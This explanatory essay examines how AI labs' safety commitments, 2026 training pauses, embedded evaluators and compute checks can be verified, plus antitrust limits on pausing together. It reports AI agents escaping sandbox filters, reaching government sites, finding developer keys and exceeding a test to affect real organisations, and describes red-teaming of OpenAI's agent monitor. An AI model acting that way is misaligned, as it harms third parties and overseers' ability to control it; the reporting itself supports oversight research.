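Anthropic's promise to hold back a model it could not make safe always had an exception. The 2023 version of its framework let Anthropic loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being on course to cause a catastrophe. A footnote in the 2024 version broadened the exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then add little to the total risk.

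The third version, dated 24 February 2026, more or less made the exception the policy. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also said that tests had proved too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that some of the strongest security measures were beyond any single company, and that governments had not acted.

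Some of this was new information in 2026, particularly how hard the tests were to interpret, but the argument about competitors was already familiar. Anthropic knew in 2023 that rivals might keep going if it paused, and a promise to pause unilaterally matters only if they do. The company had apparently hoped that other labs and governments would make similar commitments before it had to keep its own.

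In the new version, Anthropic committed to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, seeking outside review in some cases, and setting public goals for its safety work. It also said it would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. A rival could not easily rely on this last promise, because Anthropic decides whether either condition holds, and a company nearly level with OpenAI can always doubt that it is leading.

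OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 states that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's framework says that its measures may protect society only if other companies provide similar protection.

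Such a clause is sensible for one company, because a safeguard that stops OpenAI's model from helping with a cyberattack does little good if the attacker can use another company's equally capable model. But if every careful lab has the same clause, a single careless release can lead them all to weaken their safeguards. The fourth condition slows this decline but doesn't prevent it, because each lab needs to stay only slightly above the least careful one. The public announcement is more useful, since rivals would at least learn that OpenAI had lowered its standard and why.

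There is no public sign that OpenAI has used the clause. It began rewriting the framework in August 2026 after an accident of its own, and it made its rules for training stricter.

### The promise to help a rival

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, contains a much more generous promise. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" it. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years. The charter's stated concern is that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for adequate precautions.

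OpenAI's commitment to stop competing with, and start assisting, a value-aligned rival that comes close to building AGI first would solve the coordination problem directly, because a leader that expected help from its closest pursuer could slow down. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is value-aligned, whether it is close and what assistance means. Altman's remark that he mostly trusted Anthropic and believed it cared about safety seems to partly meet the first condition, but OpenAI has not stopped competing with Anthropic.

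In OpenAI's defence, the charter also assumes that the other project is ahead. When two labs are almost level, each can reasonably think it will finish first, so the promise would never apply when a race is most dangerous. The two companies came closest to joining forces in November 2023, when OpenAI's board proposed a merger to Anthropic, but the board was then looking to replace Altman.

### How companies score on their public commitments

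In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, share information about risks, protect their model weights and help people recognise AI-generated content. Nine more companies joined later.

Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring rubric and graded all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

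These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company that guards its weights well but doesn't say so gets no credit, and companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in detail. OpenAI could score highly while losing many of its safety staff. The low marks for security therefore don't prove that 11 companies broke their word, but a rival reading the public record could not have told whether they had kept it.

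The Seoul promises to publish a safety framework were easier to check. The deadline was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Of the original 16 companies and the few that joined later, 12 eventually published a framework, some of them late. xAI had only a draft by the deadline, missed the new date it set for a final version, and published one in August 2025.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best existing practice from all 12 would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies gave a numerical limit for the risk they would tolerate or said which capabilities would make them pause development.

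Mining and aviation have had decades to develop such practices, so low marks for documents only a year or two old are not very surprising. The missing pause thresholds matter more here, because the companies were free to say when they would pause and nearly all of them did not.

Signatories and critics can also disagree about what a commitment requires. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published the model's safety report only weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them, and had described the March version as experimental. If an experimental version doesn't count as a release, a company can offer a model to the public without a safety report and still keep its promise.

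### OpenAI's two pauses

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI went much further than any of these commitments required. It disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, and OpenAI considered it the stage most in need of monitoring. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold.

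OpenAI paused because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July and because, on 7 August, it concluded that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability under the Preparedness Framework. It used the pause to isolate its experiments more fully from the internet, test its defences and extend its monitoring.

OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays" to its research. The new monitoring permanently uses computing power equal to roughly a fifth of what the monitored models use, so an experiment that needed 100 chips to run the model might now need about 120. A suspicious action triggers an alert within about 30 minutes. If staff can't rule out a serious breach within the next 30 minutes, they are expected to stop the work.

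Whether OpenAI kept its earlier promise is debatable. The 2025 framework called for halting further development at the Critical level until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI specified stricter safeguards and left many experiments with Astra paused until they met those safeguards, but it allowed others to continue. It had also established only that Astra might be at the Critical level. Under the framework's wording, a critic could call this a partial halt and OpenAI could call it full compliance.

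Anthropic did not join OpenAI's partial pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic had concluded in a 186-page report four days before OpenAI's announcement that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there. Anthropic had some grounds for treating its case differently. Its models had also gained unauthorised access to other systems during tests, but they had not broken out of anything, because staff had mistakenly given them internet access. Still, Anthropic had said in June that it would expect to slow down if others verifiably did the same. OpenAI's pause was the first occasion to apply that condition, and nobody outside OpenAI could verify the pause.

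The second pause began with a smaller incident on 20 September. An agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filter that controlled which internet addresses it could reach, and connected to a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run, and then all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

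OpenAI announced the wider pause on 25 September, hours after revealing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that agents had found developer keys for a Department of Education system and had reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online. Neither case appeared to expose private data. The evaluator Transluce also said that agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had tried and failed to hack into an Education Department site, but OpenAI had not confirmed this. The bad publicity gave OpenAI a commercial reason to be seen to stop. But the flaw it had found was real, and it could have chosen a cheaper gesture.

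OpenAI later wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that the second pause ended on 1 October. On 23 October, Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the company's statement that it had resumed training. A rival that relied on the news might have thought for three weeks that OpenAI was still paused. As far as anyone knows, this did no harm, but labs that meant to match each other's pauses would need to know within days when one had ended.

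OpenAI also had to consider its own staff. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety non-profit, told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left without the August pause. The company had recently lost its head of safety systems, its head of ethics and a former leader of its safety teams. Its researchers had influence over the company that no signatory of a White House commitment had, because they knew what the models were doing and could take their skills to a competitor.

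### Holding back Mythos

Anthropic's costliest act of restraint in 2026 was to limit sales of a model. In April it decided not to put Claude Mythos Preview on general release, citing a leap in its ability to hack. It instead gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had a similar model. The programme, Project Glasswing, included Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic in AI.

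Sceptics suspected Anthropic of calling Mythos too dangerous to sell in order to advertise how powerful it was. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was a real jump, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Anthropic therefore had reason to be cautious, though its caution was also good publicity.

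On 9 June, two months after the restriction began, Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. So Amodei's figure of four months must either start from an earlier date, perhaps when the model was first ready, or refer to something other than Fable 5's release.

Anthropic could still use Mythos to build its next model, which matters more to a rival. OpenAI's pauses were shorter but directly slowed its research, so they would have been more reassuring to a lab worried about losing the race.

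The Mythos restriction did spread in one respect. By August, Axios reported, both companies were releasing some models to chosen partners first. A developer gives up less this way than by stopping a training run, because partners pay, the developer learns how people use the model, and the delay is usually short.

### Which promises have lasted

Companies have mostly kept their promises to publish documents. Publishing takes little effort, and anyone can see whether a document exists. When a company is late, as xAI and Google were, critics can point to the missing report, and the company usually publishes it.

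Promises of resources are harder for outsiders to check. In July 2023 OpenAI promised the team led by Sutskever and Leike a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, to be provided over four years. In May 2024, when OpenAI was already dissolving the team, Fortune cited people familiar with the team's work who said that the team had never received anything close to that amount and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI had published no figures that would have let outsiders notice the shortfall sooner.

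Promises to stop have the worst record. Anthropic withdrew its promise without ever pausing under it, and OpenAI has never acted on its charter's promise to assist a rival. Yet OpenAI stopped training twice in 2026, each time after finding a fault in its own systems that it could describe and repair, and resumed once it had done so. Labs seem to find it much easier to pause for a specific fault than for a general risk, because they know when they can start again. An agreement on pacing might last longer if it tied each slowdown to specific safety work.

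This is a small sample, and most of it comes from two companies. The pauses were also recent, and competition may matter more when a pause would last for months. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that smaller training runs and evaluations continued while the largest runs were on hold. Astra was only delayed, and by December a version of it was among the strongest models on the market.

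The law has begun to make these promises enforceable. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with that law and the EU's AI Act. The framework mainly covers released models, and covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might evade oversight.

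The first public dispute under the law was over the wording of OpenAI's safety framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods, and that this one could not. It conceded that the text was ambiguous.

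SB 53 also lets a company change its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic did so that same month, when it dropped its promise to pause even if rivals did not. A rival can now expect a developer to follow its published rules and explain any changes, but the law does not stop the developer from removing a rule the rival was relying on.

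## Whether a developer's conduct can be checked without trusting it

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the rules it has published, but a rival still has to find out whether it did. Most of what rivals know about each other's unreleased models comes from the models' developers. Before slowing down because a rival has promised to, a lab would want to check at least four things, and each check would expose something the rival prefers to hide.

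| What a rival needs to know | Who could check | What the check might expose |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a large training run is under way | The data centre's owner, satellite analysts, an inspector on site | How many chips the developer has, and when its next model is due |
| How capable the newest model is | An outside tester with access to unreleased models | How far ahead or behind the developer is |
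| Whether the promised tests took place | An evaluator who can read internal records | Test questions, and ways around the safeguards |
| Whether the developer reported its incidents | An evaluator with the logs, a victim, a government tester | Security holes and customers' data |

An inspector can tell a rival that a model is below an agreed limit without revealing by how much, but the inspector has to see the exact figure to vouch for it. The rival then has to trust the inspector, which is easier than trusting a competitor if the inspector gains nothing from the race.

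Even an honest developer needs checking, because it can miss incidents in its own records. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its models' test sessions and disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while gathering records for the evaluation nonprofit METR, Anthropic staff found a set that the search had missed, containing a fourth case from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of about 481 million records, which found nothing else as serious. Anthropic had not hidden the fourth case, but it might never have found it without METR's request.

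A government tester can also publish what it sees. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported on its own hacking tests of Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic could not have kept this quiet, but the institute knew about it only because it was running the tests, and most of a developer's work happens without a government watching. The White House has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China, which Amodei welcomes, but each government could tell the other only what it had learned from its own companies.

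### Six outsiders at Anthropic

In September Amodei described three jobs for embedded evaluators: verifying that a company keeps its safety commitments, reporting incidents, and helping assess the alignment of models during and after training. He called the evaluators the key to making any promise about pacing verifiable.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that they can publish their conclusions without Anthropic's consent. Anthropic can, however, make them remove some sensitive details. The company is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting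 firm Accenture, and was in early discussions with Hugging Face. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. The evaluators are supposed to read the confidential evidence and tell everyone else what they conclude from it.

On 5 November METR published the first results under this arrangement, an assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying this was to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could at least disclose the removal, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence it was and was not able to discuss, so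 readers know roughly where the gaps are.

Anthropic's reason is fair, but it means that rival labs in particular cannot see the evidence. They have to rely on METR's judgement, and METR acknowledges that much of what Anthropic removed could be interpreted in several ways.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but writes in her own name, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that developers' claims about safety are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She would rather have evaluators investigate as scientists do and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Competitors, who find it socially and legally awkward to exchange details in private, would learn from this evidence. Scientists outside the industry could join in, and everyone could see which evaluators were good. Anthropic's redactions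 limit all of these benefits.

OpenAI and Anthropic promised on the same day to admit embedded evaluators. The best-documented case of outsiders working inside OpenAI came earlier. From 21 July to 11 August, David Rein of METR and Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, tried to find ways around the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They could read the company's code and the monitor's instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen of its staff. They found several new vulnerabilities. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes the 61-page report they gave OpenAI, which concentrated on how much of the agents' work the system monitored and whether an agent could disable it.

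A three-week visit can find faults in a system but cannot show what the company does for the rest of the year. The exercise also covered the monitoring only as it stood on 21 July. By early December OpenAI did not appear to have announced a resident team like Anthropic's, although the White House Accord's timetable gave it until the end of the month to hire an auditor.

An agreement among several labs would also need results that could be compared. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) made a start by assessing the danger from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise.

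### What METR's October review could not rule out

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report arguing that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developer did not intend (misalignment). METR's review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), appeared on 20 October. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do so much harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

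They also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader is 80% sure the risk is low, and that a method gives a reassuring result 90% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high. A reassuring result would then raise the reader's confidence only to about 86%. If the method missed a high risk only 10% of the time, that result would raise it to about 97%.

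A rival should therefore not treat the review as lasting assurance, because a model's limited capability protects the public only until the next model arrives. By November, Anthropic had several newer models.

The reviewers read an internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the public version would have been too optimistic about the monitoring, and still cannot tell by how much. This is good evidence for giving evaluators inside access, and a reason to be wary of conclusions that rest on what a developer chooses to publish.

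The review was modest, since it relied entirely on Anthropic's own report and lacked the access that the resident team received later. METR had warned in 2025, after reviewing an earlier report, that its methods would not withstand a developer that set out to game them. The older, stricter terms also let Anthropic stop publication, but it removed nothing, so the critical findings appeared in full. The reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. Most of the best evidence went unpublished under the newer terms, because a right to publish is worth less when the subject is commercially sensitive.

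METR had been more critical earlier in the year. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support the claim that catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a second review of the August report, agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

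That disagreement would matter a great deal in an agreement on pacing. At present, when a lab and its evaluator read the same evidence differently, the lab has the final say. If crossing a threshold obliged a lab to slow down, a rival would want to know who settled such disagreements.

### Who chooses the inspector, and who pays

The blogger SE Gyges (2026) doubts that METR can check Anthropic at all, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to the company, has too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges compares this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw.

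METR depends on developers less for money than for access, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. METR says it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, and its practice has been to take no fees from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access and computing credits. An evaluator that annoyed Anthropic could lose the access that makes its work valuable, even if its income was safe.

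Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. The consultancy Accenture is much too large to depend on Anthropic, but the two have been business partners since December 2025, so Accenture gains when customers trust Claude.

Amodei's precedent, the bank supervisor, is stronger on these points. American law lets federal examiners inspect a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Banks pay for this through compulsory fees, but they cannot choose their examiners or turn them away. If the examiners find a dangerous practice, their agency can order the bank to stop it. METR can't order anyone to do anything, but it can publish its conclusions, whereas bank examiners usually keep their findings secret.

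Supervisors with all these powers still miss things or act too late. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on derivatives trades made in London, although one agency alone had about 65 full-time examiners at the bank. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, three times the average for similar banks. The supervisors had noticed many of its problems but had not forced it to fix them.

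The comparison does weaken one of Gyges's complaints. JPMorgan had about 260,000 employees in 2012, or about 4,000 for each of those examiners, so six evaluators may not be too few for a company of Anthropic's size. The evaluators have a harder job than the examiners, though, because banking has settled rules about what counts as a safe balance sheet and AI has no equivalent.

The best evidence on who should choose and pay the inspector comes from a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran the experiment and described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories had been hiring their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random,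 paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then cut their pollution.

AI developers could copy most of this without a new law. They could pay into a common fund, let someone else assign the evaluators, and promise not to dismiss them before the end of a fixed term. Accreditation would exclude incompetent evaluators but not lenient ones. The repeat measurements would be the difficult part. Anyone can measure a chimney's smoke again, but two teams of evaluators might reach different verdicts on the same model without either making a mistake. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face says that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

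A shared evaluator would also attract spies, as a standards body would. In 2026, attackers stole a key from METR that gave access to public models, and later that year attackers probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

### Perplexity as a common yardstick

An agreement to limit capability would need a way to measure it. Tests with fixed tasks are becoming less useful for this, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capability is getting harder to measure. On 22 November, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed measuring it by perplexity, which does not depend on finding ever harder tasks.

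A language model reads a text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity measures how well it predicted the tokens that actually came next. If the model gave those N tokens the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, then

perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N ).

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. Suppose a text has three tokens, to which the model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative logs are 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079, their average is 1.386, and exp(1.386) is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that gave every token in the text a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

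Researchers usually quote the average itself, which they call the loss. OpenAI has tracked it privately since at least 2019, and since GPT-3.5 has measured it on internal code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) puts the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (a perplexity of 2.7). Models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1). Under Pachocki's plan, which the Altman-Brockman proposal took up a week later, labs would agree not to train models below a certain loss until they could monitor them well enough.

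In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Pachocki acknowledges that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus was unsure that perplexity was the right measure for pacing but thought it much better than computing power alone, because much recent progress has come from using computing power more efficiently.

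Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing his company's curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool because it helps predict how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he has three objections to using it as a limit.

First, loss does not account for reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. The Japanese news site oaoage reproduces more of Kaplan's figures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss, but score 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 has a loss of about 0.876 and scores 137, while o3 has a loss of about 0.902 and scores 149. A limit of 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 was more capable.

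Kaplan also objects that a developer can change the score through its choice of training methods or the format of the test. The three-token example shows how easily this could happen. The model gave the whole text a probability of 1/64, so its perplexity was 4. If another model gave the text the same probability but divided it into two tokens, its perplexity would be 8, the square root of 64. A lab close to a capability limit would gain by using longer tokens, because the higher perplexity would make its model look less capable than it is. Measuring loss per character would prevent this, but it would not stop a lab from leaving most computer code out of pretraining, scoring badly on a test made of code, and teaching the model to program afterwards.

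His last objection is that if an agreement limited only pretraining, labs would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". A model rewarded for high scores can learn to deceive whoever scores it.

Each lab measures loss on its own private code, so outsiders can compare how fast the two labs' loss curves fall but not how high they are. Independent evaluators could solve this by running every lab's models on a single collection of text that they keep secret. Each lab would have to reveal only one number per model, but it would have to let the evaluators use the model before its safety training.

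OpenAI does not seem to have answered Kaplan point by point. In an interview published on 7 December, Pachocki repeated that "we must establish a stopping point". The two men may be closer than the exchange suggests, since Kaplan himself summarises the plan as having limits based on "loss and other measurements". Kaplan wants to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research, with embedded evaluators helping to check the results. The Rupture Brief points out that neither of OpenAI's November essays named an outside verifier.

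Perplexity is probably best used as a warning. A sharp drop in a lab's loss means it has a stronger base model, which gives its rivals reason to ask about safeguards, but they learn very little if the loss stays level.

### Checking computing power and training

A lab that promises to postpone a training run needs to prove that it is not training. The largest runs are hard to hide. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the size at which SB 53 starts to count a model as a frontier model, would take about 29 days on 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, in a data centre using around 140 megawatts. This assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, roughly what an H100 achieves in training.

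Outsiders can now find the largest data centres. Epoch AI tracks them through satellite images and public permits, and estimates their power from their cooling equipment. But the images cannot show whether a company is training a new model or serving customers with an old one.

Cloud companies can see how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that these companies keep records of this use and help governments check them. Much of this would need no new technology, and the records would show how much computing a customer uses without revealing its code or data. But a cloud company may compete with its customers. Google, for example, rents chips to Anthropic and would have to report on it. The records should therefore go to a neutral inspector, and labs that own their data centres would need an inspector on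 site.

Rules based on the size of a training run are also becoming less effective. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, revealed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a single training run, often far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A rule that applied only above that figure would have missed these models, some of which had advanced the frontier. Reinforcement learning adds to the problem because a model spends much of it generating answers, which looks like ordinary use from outside.

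More precise checks would have to involve the chips. Recent Nvidia chips can produce a signed statement that they are genuine and running approved low-level software. Banks and hospitals can use this to protect data on rented machines, but a lab that owns its machines can physically open them. In October 2025, TEE.fail described an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment, attached to a server's memory, to steal the secret keys used to sign such statements. The attacker could then make Nvidia's protection appear to be on when it was not. For now, a rival should believe a chip's statement only if an inspector can also confirm that nobody has tampered with the machine.

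Other methods exist mainly on paper. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) sets out one of the most complete schemes:

1. Each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the model weights it is working on.
2. The developer keeps a full record of every large training run, including the data and intermediate versions of the weights.
3. Inspectors collect fingerprints from a random sample of chips, and the developer has to match each one to a run it has declared.
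4. The inspectors repeat short stretches of the run to confirm that the record is true.

The sample of chips that inspectors check can be small. If a fraction f of the chips is working on a secret run, inspectors who check n chips at random will find at least one of them with a probability of 1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>. To have a 95% chance of catching a run that occupies 1% of the chips, they need to check 299, however many chips there are in total. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, a secret run on 1% of them would take almost eight years to complete 10<sup>26</sup> operations. With detection this likely, a moderate penalty would be enough to deter cheating.

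These odds hold only if the inspectors have a complete list of chips and nobody can forge a fingerprint or a training record. Neither condition is assured yet. Repeating a calculation on different chips gives slightly different results, so inspectors have to tolerate small errors, and a developer can cheat without exceeding that tolerance. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023), Congyu Fang and colleagues attacked an earlier scheme based on training records and found ways to forge a record with much less computation than real training requires.

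A developer could in principle use a cryptographic method, the zero-knowledge proof, to show that it trained a model as it said, without revealing the model or the data. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove one step in the training of an image model with 10 million parameters. Frontier models are at least ten thousand times larger, and their training takes a great many steps.

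Simpler checks would be enough for the promises labs have made so far. Anthropic has said it will not begin its next pretraining run before January. METR's six evaluators could check the company's records of which jobs its chips are running and publish a weekly statement that the run had not started. They could compare the total in the records with the cloud companies' bills to make sure no group of chips was missing. OpenAI would learn nothing about the next model except that Anthropic had not yet begun to train it.

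## Whether rivals may lawfully agree to slow down

If Anthropic decided on its own to delay its next training run, METR's evaluators could assure OpenAI every week that the run had not started, and this would raise little legal difficulty. If the two companies had agreed to wait, the same assurances could be used as evidence against them in court, because an agreement among rivals to hold back their products resembles a cartel.

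Members of an ordinary cartel agree to sell less to raise prices. Labs that agreed to improve their models more slowly could also profit, since each could spend less on research without losing customers to the others. They might have a much better motive than a cartel, but their customers would still wait longer for better products. Judges look mainly at an agreement's effect on competition and give little weight to good intentions.

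### How American courts judge an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law since 1890, bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so the courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints.

Courts condemn some agreements outright, or "per se", without hearing any justification. Price-fixing is the classic example, and courts usually treat a bare agreement to limit output the same way. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm an agreement does to competition against the good it does. The choice of method often decides the case, because a defendant under the per se rule cannot argue that the agreement was useful.

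Nicholas Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court might condemn a coordinated pause per se, since the labs would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. He cites *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court said that limits on output are ordinarily condemned per se. The NCAA, which runs American college sport, had limited how many football games its members could televise. The Court applied the rule of reason instead, because teams cannot hold a competition without some joint rules, but still found the limit unlawful. A court could likewise apply the rule of reason to a pause and still find it unlawful.

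Labs that agreed to slow down would struggle to use safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended a rule that forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that competition on price would lead to poor work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, and the engineers could not ask a court to make an exception for their industry.

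The labs' argument for pacing is uncomfortably close to the engineers', since the labs also say that competition makes them careless. They could reply that the engineers' rule covered every project, however simple, while a pause could be limited to models that had failed a safety test. Felstead adds that an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in any sale, which might make a court more lenient. But people who drive over a badly designed bridge did not hire the engineer either, which weakens that distinction. AI differs more clearly in how much harm it might do, and no court has yet decided whether that matters.

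A lab's lawyers also have to consider the consequences of losing in court. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses, and each member of a conspiracy can be liable for the whole sum. State attorneys general can sue even if federal officials choose not to, and the Justice Department can prosecute a cartel as a crime. Felstead expects the prospect of years in court to discourage the labs even from cooperation that a judge would eventually allow.

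### From shared tests to a shared speed limit

The legal risk grows as an agreement takes more decisions away from each lab. Sharing test methods carries the least legal risk, because a lab that learns a better way to detect deception in a model can still decide what to build and when to sell it. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller believes companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests.

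Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, is more worried about tests of unreleased models. He suggests that fear of legal scrutiny may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in 2025. His explanation is a guess, and both companies had good commercial reasons to keep their newest models private.

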